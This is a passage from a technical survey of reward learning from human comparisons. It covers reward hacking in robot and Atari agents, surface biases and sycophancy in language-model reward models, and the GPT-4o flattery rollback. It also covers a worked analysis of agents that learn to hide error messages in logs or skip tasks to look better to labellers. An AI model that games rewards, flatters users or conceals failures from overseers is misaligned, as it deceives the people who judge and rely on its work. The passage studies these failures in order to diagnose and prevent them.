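Removing information from the reward model's inputs had the largest effect. When the inputs included the food's location, the feeding agent succeeded 97% of the time. (This is higher than the 60% above, probably because the reward model was a larger network.) When they didn't, the success rate fell to 4%, and the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time, even without the food's location. A robot can learn to hold a spoon level without tracking what is on it, but a reward model needs information about the spill to account for the labeller's dislike of a run. Researchers should therefore check that the reward model's inputs include whatever the labellers were looking at.

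Scratching failed even with all the relevant information, a larger network and no irrelevant inputs. The robot had to touch the right spot, move the tool between touches and limit its force, and the reward model could not combine these conditions from the raw readings. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added one input indicating whether the robot had just scratched.

Two standard remedies for overoptimisation also failed. A penalty for departing from the labelled behaviour made the agent worse. After fifty rounds of new comparisons on the agent's current behaviour, the agent still performed poorly even though the reward model's test error was low. This second result is hard to reconcile with the Atari experiments, where continued labelling prevented lasting reward hacking. Tien and colleagues call it preliminary. They also kept training the same reward model and policy instead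 of starting again, which may have made early mistakes harder to undo.

### Training a new agent as a test

When an agent and a reward model learn together, the comparisons cover the agent's current behaviour. The agent may have learned its skill from a series of reward models, each accurate about its behaviour at the time, and a new agent may be unable to learn the task from the last one alone. McKinney, Duan and colleagues (2023) tested for this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* by freezing the reward model and training new agents on it from scratch, as Ibarz and colleagues had briefly done on Atari.

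On the cheetah robot, McKinney and colleagues varied the first agent's training from 1 million to 8 million steps but kept the number of comparisons the same. With more steps, the first agent did better, but new agents trained on its reward model did worse. The researchers trained ten reward models for each setting and five new agents on each model, so the result does not come from a single run.

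They suggest that the comparisons were too similar. An agent trained for 8 million steps soon runs well, so nearly all its clips show good running. The reward model learns to distinguish good running from slightly better running, but gets few examples of the progress from bad to good that a new agent has to make. The effect didn't clearly appear in their small gridworlds, but the hypothesis fits the results of Tien and colleagues, whose cheetah runs ranged from random to expert and produced a roughly correct reward.

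The reward model failed differently in a gridworld with two rooms joined by a doorway, where the agent earned reward for staying in the inner room. The first agents mostly stayed there, so the reward model had little data from the outer room and sometimes gave parts of it a very high reward. With a single reward model, some new agents did much better than the first agents, but almost as many did much worse. With the average of five models, every new agent did at least as well as the first agents. The first agents did about equally well with one model or five, so the usual test would not have shown the difference.

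Averaging helps because it reduces the largest error, which is the one that attracts the agent. Suppose a reward model's errors on 100 unfamiliar squares are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1. The largest error will be about 2.5 on average. If five models make independent errors, the standard deviation of their average is $1/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.45$, and the largest error is about 1.1. If the inner room is worth 2 more than the outer one, a new agent will usually go to the outer room with the single model, but not with the average of five.

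A developer who needs only one agent in one environment can keep that agent and discard the reward model. Training a second agent on the reward model matters when someone will reuse it with another algorithm or a larger policy, as language model developers do when they download a finished reward model. If the task has no true reward, people can compare the second agent's behaviour with the first one's.

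### Rewarding the means as an end

A labeller will probably prefer a clip of the parcel robot picking up a parcel to one of it wandering around with nothing. Picking up a parcel earns no true reward, but it makes a delivery possible. A reward model trained on the assumption that the preferred clip earned more reward will reward the robot for holding a parcel, and the robot may then hold one forever. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) reduces the problem to three states.

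The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$. When an attempt succeeds, the agent moves to the means state, where it can stay or move on to the end state. The end state gives a large reward $M$ and sends the agent back to the common state. The table uses $M = 20$ and $\epsilon = 1/15$. A state's *value* is how much more total reward the best policy earns on average when starting from that state than from the common one.

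| State | True reward | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 |
| Means | −1 | 16.8 |
| End | 20 | 18.9 |

The best policy always moves on. A round trip takes 17 steps on average, 15 of them in the common state, and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or 1.12 per step.

Suppose the learned reward equals the value. A round trip earns 16.8 + 18.9 = 35.7, or 2.1 per step, but staying at the means earns 16.8 on every step. The agent stays there and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the lowest possible average.

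A much smaller error can have the same effect. Let the learned reward be a mixture:

$$\hat r = (1 - \beta)\,r + \beta V$$

With the numbers above, the agent gets stuck once $\beta$ exceeds about 0.13. If $M$ is 1,000 and $\epsilon$ is 1/1,000, that threshold drops to about 0.002. Marklund and colleagues proved that for any fixed $\beta$ above zero, the agent gets stuck if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough.

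They also showed how comparisons can produce such a reward. Suppose a labeller judges a clip by the reward in it plus the value of its last state. Two one-step clips start in state $s$ and end in $s_A$ and $s_B$. The labeller chooses the first with probability

$$\sigma\big(r(s) + V(s_A) - r(s) - V(s_B)\big) = \sigma\big(V(s_A) - V(s_B)\big)$$

A summed-reward model that scores each state separately predicts that state $s_A$ will be preferred to state $s_B$ with probability $\sigma(\hat r(s_A) - \hat r(s_B))$. If unlimited comparisons between single states link all the states, the learned reward equals the value plus a constant. With longer clips, the model learns some mixture of reward and value.

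A labeller who judged by regret would make the same choices here, because both clips start in the same state. Judging by regret can lead to a shaped reward, which is harmless because it subtracts a state's value when the agent leaves. A model that scores states one at a time can't subtract this value, so the agent can collect it repeatedly.

Marklund and colleagues expect trouble when the agent can't often return to the most rewarding states and can easily stay in or return to a state that is valuable but unrewarding. Their theorems about bad outcomes cover only the three-state example, and they doubt that a real learned reward would be an exact mixture of reward and value. For a realistic case, they point to Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent trained by Ibarz and colleagues climbed to the top of a ladder and stayed there instead of finishing the level. A labeller's foresight may have caused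 this, but the reward model could also have credited the ladder for points that came just after it in the same clip.

They also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for gradually longer. A reward model trained on their transcripts might reward each short success. Cured patients stop coming, so the AI therapist could collect more reward by never moving them beyond the first minute. The argument applies less to a language model that writes one answer and gets one score, because it can't collect the same reward repeatedly.

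### Surface features in language models

With text, the wrong feature is often part of an answer's form. Researchers can detect this with *matched pairs*, which are answers with the same content that differ in one feature. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models this way, including the leader on RewardBench 2 at the time.

A test of whether length affects reward models' choices used school mathematics questions, each with a correct answer (171 words on average), a wrong answer (184 words) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). Padding shouldn't affect how often a model picks the correct answer over the wrong one. The oldest model did no better than chance with the shorter correct answers but usually picked the padded ones. Several newer models chose the wrong answer more often when the correct one was padded. Their developers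 had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected.

Expressing doubt also lowered the reward. When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models also scored wrong answers higher without the phrase than with it. Training a policy on such a model rewards it for sounding certain even when it is guessing.

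Formatting can affect a reward model's scores as much as content does. *SteerRM* (2026) cites results from RM-Bench, a benchmark that controls for style, in which many reward models performed close to chance on the hard setting.

Fein and colleagues also found that reward models still favour agreement with the user, the fault that led OpenAI to withdraw a flattering model in 2025. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) measures this unusually directly, using a reward model that is a weighted sum of named behaviours. The weights were fitted to choices that Google's language model Gemma made, guided by the constitution Anthropic wrote for Claude. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive. The reward model may have reproduced a bias already present in Gemma's choices.

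Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, describe a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing an apology. The policy learned to exploit this and kept apologising until training collapsed. They give only one example and don't report how often this happens, so it is much weaker evidence than the tests with matched pairs.

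### Looking inside a reward model

A *saliency map* shows how much the reward would change if each input changed slightly. For the parcel robot in the hall, the learned reward $x$ has a slope of +1 everywhere, while the true reward has a slope of +1 before the door and −1 after it. The mistake is visible on a run that passes the door, because the learned slope stays positive. Tien and colleagues saw this pattern in the feeding task, where the slope stayed positive even behind the patient's head. The labelled hall clips would not have shown the mistake, because the learned slope is correct for all of them, so it is important to draw the map on runs of the trained agent.

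The spinning arm was harder to diagnose because the slope for joint speed was small. Tien and colleagues also had to plot how much each input varied during a run, since a small slope can still produce a large reward if the input changes enough.

*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) used saliency maps to examine reward models fitted directly to true rewards, so labelling mistakes could not cause any faults. In one gridworld, an agent earned 1 for reaching a goal square in one of two corners. The reward model received an image from before each step and another from after it. The model should have needed the first image to locate the goal, because the agent covers the goal on arrival, but the saliency map showed that it used almost only the second. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the model gave a reward whenever no goal was visible, and edited the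 images to check.

| Edited image | Correct reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| No goal | 0 | Close to 1 |
| Two goals, with the agent on one | 1 | Close to 0 |
| Many goals, with the agent on one | 1 | Negative |

The guess was right, but the flaw in the learned reward did little harm. In a world with two goals, agents trained on the learned reward did about as well as agents trained on the true reward, because covering a goal still earned more than leaving both visible. The learned reward would fail badly in a world where the agent could remove the goals some other way.

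For Atari games, Michaud and colleagues blurred one part of the screen at a time and measured how much the reward changed. In Breakout, the ball mattered most. In Seaquest, the score display mattered most, which confirms that researchers are right to cover it. The score did not help the Breakout model because that game updates it one step late. With the display removed, an agent trained on the Seaquest model still earned 540 points, compared with 934 for one trained on the true reward. A saliency map can show what a reward model depends on, but researchers still have to train an agent to find out how much that dependence matters.

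For language models, Fein and colleagues went a step further and removed some of the features they found. They took the reward model's internal activations (the numbers it computes before the final score) for examples with a feature and for matched examples without it. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction $\mathbf{p}$. They then subtracted the part of each activation $\mathbf{h}$ that lies in this direction:

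$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p} \cdot \mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

This reduced the biases related to length, doubt and answer order without significantly lowering accuracy on RewardBench 2. *SteerRM* looks for style features with sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into many separate features. The weighted sum in *From Constitutions to Control* lets a developer forbid a positive weight on sycophancy, but this works only for behaviours that somebody thought to list.

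Sycophancy and a preference for the writing style of particular language models were hard to remove by subtraction. Fein and colleagues suggest that such features can't easily be separated from real quality or from each other. For example, users are often right, and a good answer then agrees with them, so a reward model can't simply ignore agreement.

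## When the labels do not express what people want

A reward model can fit its labels accurately and still be wrong if the labels don't express what people want. Suppose the parcel robot breaks a vase in one clip, and the labeller prefers that clip anyway. She may want to encourage the robot for trying a new route, or the vase may have been out of the camera's view. She may also care less about vases than the other labellers do. In each case, fitting the labels more closely would only make the model learn the wrong preference more exactly.

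### Labellers who try to teach

In the Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues, the human labellers were told to judge only the outcome visible in each clip. But they also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, presumably to encourage it. This led to what the researchers call "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour.

This is the same kind of problem as rewarding the parcel robot for holding a parcel. If a labeller prefers every clip in which the robot drives along the corridor towards a bedroom it has never found, the robot may learn to pace up and down the corridor. To avoid this, the labeller would have to mark down clips in which the robot turns back, which few people would think to do.

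Penalties can go wrong too. Some invented numbers show why the labeller's dislike of deaths made the agent passive in Montezuma's Revenge. If a jump towards a key worth 100 points succeeds one time in five, and a failed jump costs nothing, each attempt is worth 20 points on average. If the labels teach the model that a death is as bad as losing 30 points, an attempt is worth

$$0.2 \times 100 - 0.8 \times 30 = -4$$

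and the agent does better by standing still.

Steering can also help. OpenAI's 2017 blog post *Learning from human preferences*, which accompanied the paper by Christiano and colleagues, reports that people sometimes shaped the reward better than the person who wrote the original. In the later Atari experiments, human labels did better than synthetic ones only in BeamRider, which Ibarz and colleagues think was probably due to implicit shaping. They recommend demonstrations as a more consistent way to guide exploration.

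### Labellers who cannot see enough

OpenAI also describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. It learned instead to place its hand between the camera and the object, and the labellers approved because it appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

Improving the labeller's view is harder when the agent is a language model working on a computer. The labeller may see only a log of the agent's work, or may not have time to read everything. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) treats these two cases in the same way. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when people judge from such partial observations.

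They assume that the labeller sees an observation, forms a belief about what probably happened, and judges the run by its average return under that belief. We can call this the run's *apparent return*. Standard reward learning recovers the apparent return and not the true one. For each run, let $E^+$ be the amount by which the labeller overestimates the return and $E^-$ the amount by which the labeller underestimates it, with each set to zero when it doesn't apply. Then

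$$\text{apparent return} = \text{true return} + E^+ - E^-$$

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a policy's averages with those of a policy that is truly optimal.

| Failure | What changes in the labeller's estimates | What changes in the return |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive inflation | $E^+$ is higher | Apparent return is higher |
| Overjustification | $E^-$ is lower | True return is lower |

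Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything. An agent that overjustifies is like a student who spends her whole weekly meeting proving how hard she worked, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

They proved that if each state always produces the same observation, a policy that maximises the apparent return but not the true one must show at least one of these failures when compared with a truly optimal policy that doesn't maximise the apparent return. The learned policy has a higher apparent return than the optimal policy and a lower true return, so by the equation above its average of $E^+ - E^-$ must be higher. This means that $E^+$ has risen, $E^-$ has fallen, or both. A rise in $E^+$ together with the higher apparent return is deceptive inflation, and a fall in $E^-$ together with the lower true return is overjustification.

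### Hiding errors and padding logs

In one of their examples, an agent has to install graphics software called CUDA. It can skip the installation, attempt it normally, or attempt it with a command that hides any error message. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the labeller assigns probability $p$ to the agent having hidden a failure and probability $1-p$ to it never having tried.

For example, suppose a successful installation is worth 6, a visible failure −5, a hidden failure −6 and no attempt 0, and half of all attempts succeed. With $p = 0.5$, an empty log appears to have a return of −3.

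| Choice | True return | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the installation | 0 | −3 |
| Install normally | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 0 | 1.5 |

Let $p$ be the labeller's probability that a silent log means a hidden failure. With these rewards, the agent learns to hide errors whenever $p$ is below 5/6, because the labeller then prefers a silent log to an error message. Even a labeller who is 80% sure that silence means a hidden failure would train the agent to hide errors.

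In the other example, the agent installs NumPy, a Python package, and the log is empty if the installation works. The agent can also choose a long, detailed log, which the labeller would rather not read. Success is worth 6 with the empty log and 5 with the long one. A failure always shows an error and is worth −1. As before, half of all attempts succeed. The apparent return depends on how likely the labeller thinks it is that an empty log means success.

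| Choice | True return | Apparent return if silence means success 10% of the time | Apparent return if silence means success 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install with the silent log | 2.5 | −0.2 | 2.2 |
| Install with the long log | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Skip the installation | 0 | 0.6 | 5.4 |

The agent produces the long log if the labeller is sceptical and skips the installation if the labeller is trusting. No level of trust leads the agent to the right choice, because skipping the installation always adds nothing to the log, while an honest attempt sometimes adds an error.

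Lang and colleagues tested both examples with a synthetic labeller that had beliefs of this kind. Standard reward learning chose the wrong action in all four settings they report. When they gave the learning algorithm the labeller's beliefs, it found the best policy in three of the four, though they attribute one of those successes to luck.

More labels can't fix the remaining failure, because a successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent would have hidden an error. The labels therefore reveal only the labeller's average reward for the two cases, and the model may assign a very high reward to successes where the agent would have hidden an error. Even an algorithm that knows the labeller's beliefs exactly can then learn to hide errors.

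Nobody knows those beliefs exactly, and they differ from person to person. Lang and colleagues proved that small mistakes about them have little effect when the labels leave no such ambiguity. But people don't form beliefs about every detail of a computer's state, so it isn't clear what to model. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops the idea further but acknowledges that we can't model people's beliefs precisely, since we don't even have a list of the features they care about. Showing labellers more information is less elegant but more dependable. If full records take too long to read, a developer can have people read them for some runs and use the partial view for the rest.

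### Labellers who disagree

Labellers who have all the relevant information can still want different things. Suppose 60% of labellers prefer response A to B and B to C, while 40% prefer B to C and C to A. Which response gets the highest reward when we pool their comparisons?

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that the Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by their average win rate against the others. This is a voting rule called the *Borda count*. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give each response any score.

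| Response | Win rates against the other two | Average win rate | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 against B, 0.6 against C | 0.6 | 0 |
| B | 0.4 against A, 1.0 against C | 0.7 | 0.31 |
| C | 0.4 against A, 0 against B | 0.2 | −1.24 |

B comes first, although 60% of people prefer A to B. The fitted model predicts that only 42% do.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Where the loss is lowest, its slope with respect to each reward is zero, which requires

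$$\text{average of } \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big) = \text{average of } P(y \succ z)$$

for each response $y$, with both averages taken over the responses $z$ that it meets. The model gets every average win rate right, even if it gets individual pairs wrong. The left side increases with $r(y)$, so a response with a higher average win rate must have a higher reward.

The ranking therefore depends on which responses are in the dataset. Without C, which nobody puts first, A would win by 0.6 to 0.4. B overtakes A as soon as C appears in comparisons more than half as often as A or B does. A language model may write the same answer in twenty slightly different ways, so this could easily happen by accident. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses with many near-duplicates, but somebody has to decide which responses count as similar.

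Labellers can also gain by lying. If the 60% pretend to prefer C to B, B's average win rate drops to 0.4 and C's rises to 0.5, so A wins with 0.6.

B is not obviously the wrong answer, since everybody ranks it first or second, while 40% rank A last. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count favours responses that most people find acceptable, and that critics accuse it of favouring bland ones. Whether B is better depends on how strongly people prefer one response to another, which comparisons don't record.

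Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students with low incomes. If the information is worth 10 to each of the 20% who need it and −1 to each of the other 80%, its average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. But it wins only 20% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. They proved that no method can always recover the average value from comparisons like these, no matter how many there are. The Borda count does rank responses in the same order as the average value if the disagreement acts like random noise that affects every response equally.

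### Other ways to combine preferences

A developer can take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the model. In the example, A then beats B and C and comes first. Voting needs several labels per pair and discards the size of the majority, so the Pell Grant information still loses.

*Nash learning* looks for a policy whose responses win at least half the time against those of any other policy, instead of learning a single reward. It would also choose A in the example. It is most useful when majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because it can then give each response some of the time. Halpern and colleagues compare methods by how far the average value of the chosen response can fall below the best available. When labellers rarely make mistakes, the worst case for the Borda count is at least about twice as bad as for Nash learning, which does as well as any method can with one comparison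 per person. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) argues for representing groups in proportion to their size, which in the example would mean giving the minority's favourite some of the time. That seems fair for questions of taste but less so for questions of fact.

Siththaranjan and colleagues have the reward model output a range of possible rewards for each response, so that a wide range reveals disagreement. They tested this on comparisons for which Anthropic had instructed some labellers to choose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The reward model's input didn't include which instruction the labeller had followed. Some versions of the model were cautious, scoring each response near the bottom of its range. The researchers checked how often each version scored a harmful response above a safe one on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a model into doing harm.

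| Reward model | Preferred the harmful response | Picked the more helpful response on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution, average score | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, cautious score | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical distribution, average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical distribution, cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The benefit came from scoring cautiously, since both new models did worse than the standard one when they used average scores. The researchers tested only the reward models and didn't train a policy on them. Cautious scoring also penalises any response that a minority dislikes. It would probably make a chatbot blander, and it wouldn't fix the problem in the Pell Grant example.

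Better data would help all of these methods. If each person makes only one comparison, an even split could mean that nobody cares or that two groups feel strongly in opposite directions. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person are enough to tell these two cases apart under mild conditions. Developers should therefore at least record who gave each label.

With that record, they can also fit a separate reward model to each person or group. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) did this with simulated labellers who gave different weights to the parts of a hidden reward, such as speed and energy use. The method produces a set of policies with different trade-offs, and it came closer to agents trained on the true rewards than methods that pooled the labels did. But someone still has to choose one of the policies, and a chatbot with one default personality can't give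 each user a different policy.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the new version flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

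The update had added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the ratings score it 2 points below. If the ratings have a weight $w$ and the main signal has the rest, the honest answer's lead is

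$$(1 - w) \times 1 - w \times 2 = 1 - 3w$$

With a weight of 0.2 on the ratings, honesty wins by 0.4. With a weight of 0.4, flattery wins by 0.2.

The company's tests before the release mostly looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the users. The trial was a poor check because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had helped to train the model, so a model that had learned to please people in the moment would do well on it.

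OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the model's flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback. Users could read the flattering answers in full, but they could not see what would happen if they followed the advice. *RLHS* (2025) draws this distinction and proposes having people judge advice after they have seen its simulated consequences. That depends on a good simulation, and some consequences, such as the effect of a year of flattery on somebody's marriage, would be hard to simulate.

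We have only OpenAI's account, which the company calls an early assessment. OpenAI doesn't report what happens when the model is trained without the user ratings, so we can't say how much of the flattery those ratings caused. The company said it would add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the user trials look good.

### What a synthetic labeller can reproduce

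The usual synthetic labeller has none of these faults, and the mistakes B-Pref simulates don't include them. But researchers can program a labeller to have most of them. For example, it can prefer clips in which the agent enters a new room, or judge from a log, as in the software examples.

The people giving the labels can also disagree with each other. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this case with options numbered from 0 to 1. Everybody values an option below 0.8 at its own number. Half the population values an option $a$ of 0.8 or more at $2a$ and the other half values it at 0, so its average value is still $a$. As the theory predicts, the learned reward closely followed the Borda count, which is an option's average win rate against the other options. Option 1 has the highest average value, but its average win rate is only 0.55, the same as for option 0.45. An agent trained on this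 reward would choose an option just below 0.8. The researchers could measure this error because they knew the true values.

Simulating a labeller's fault with a program shows what effect the fault would have and whether a remedy works. It doesn't show how common the fault is among people, and it can't reveal a fault that the programmer didn't think of. For example, the contractors who coached the Atari agents had been told not to, so a program written from their instructions would not have coached the agents. Researchers also can't use a program to find out how suspicious people are of an empty log, how many students need the Pell Grant, or which answers users will regret.

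Researchers have to measure these things with people. For a sample of runs, they can have one group judge from the log and another from the full record, and count how often the two groups prefer different runs. They can give the same pairs to several labellers and ask them to explain their choices. They can also ask users again about a piece of advice a month later.
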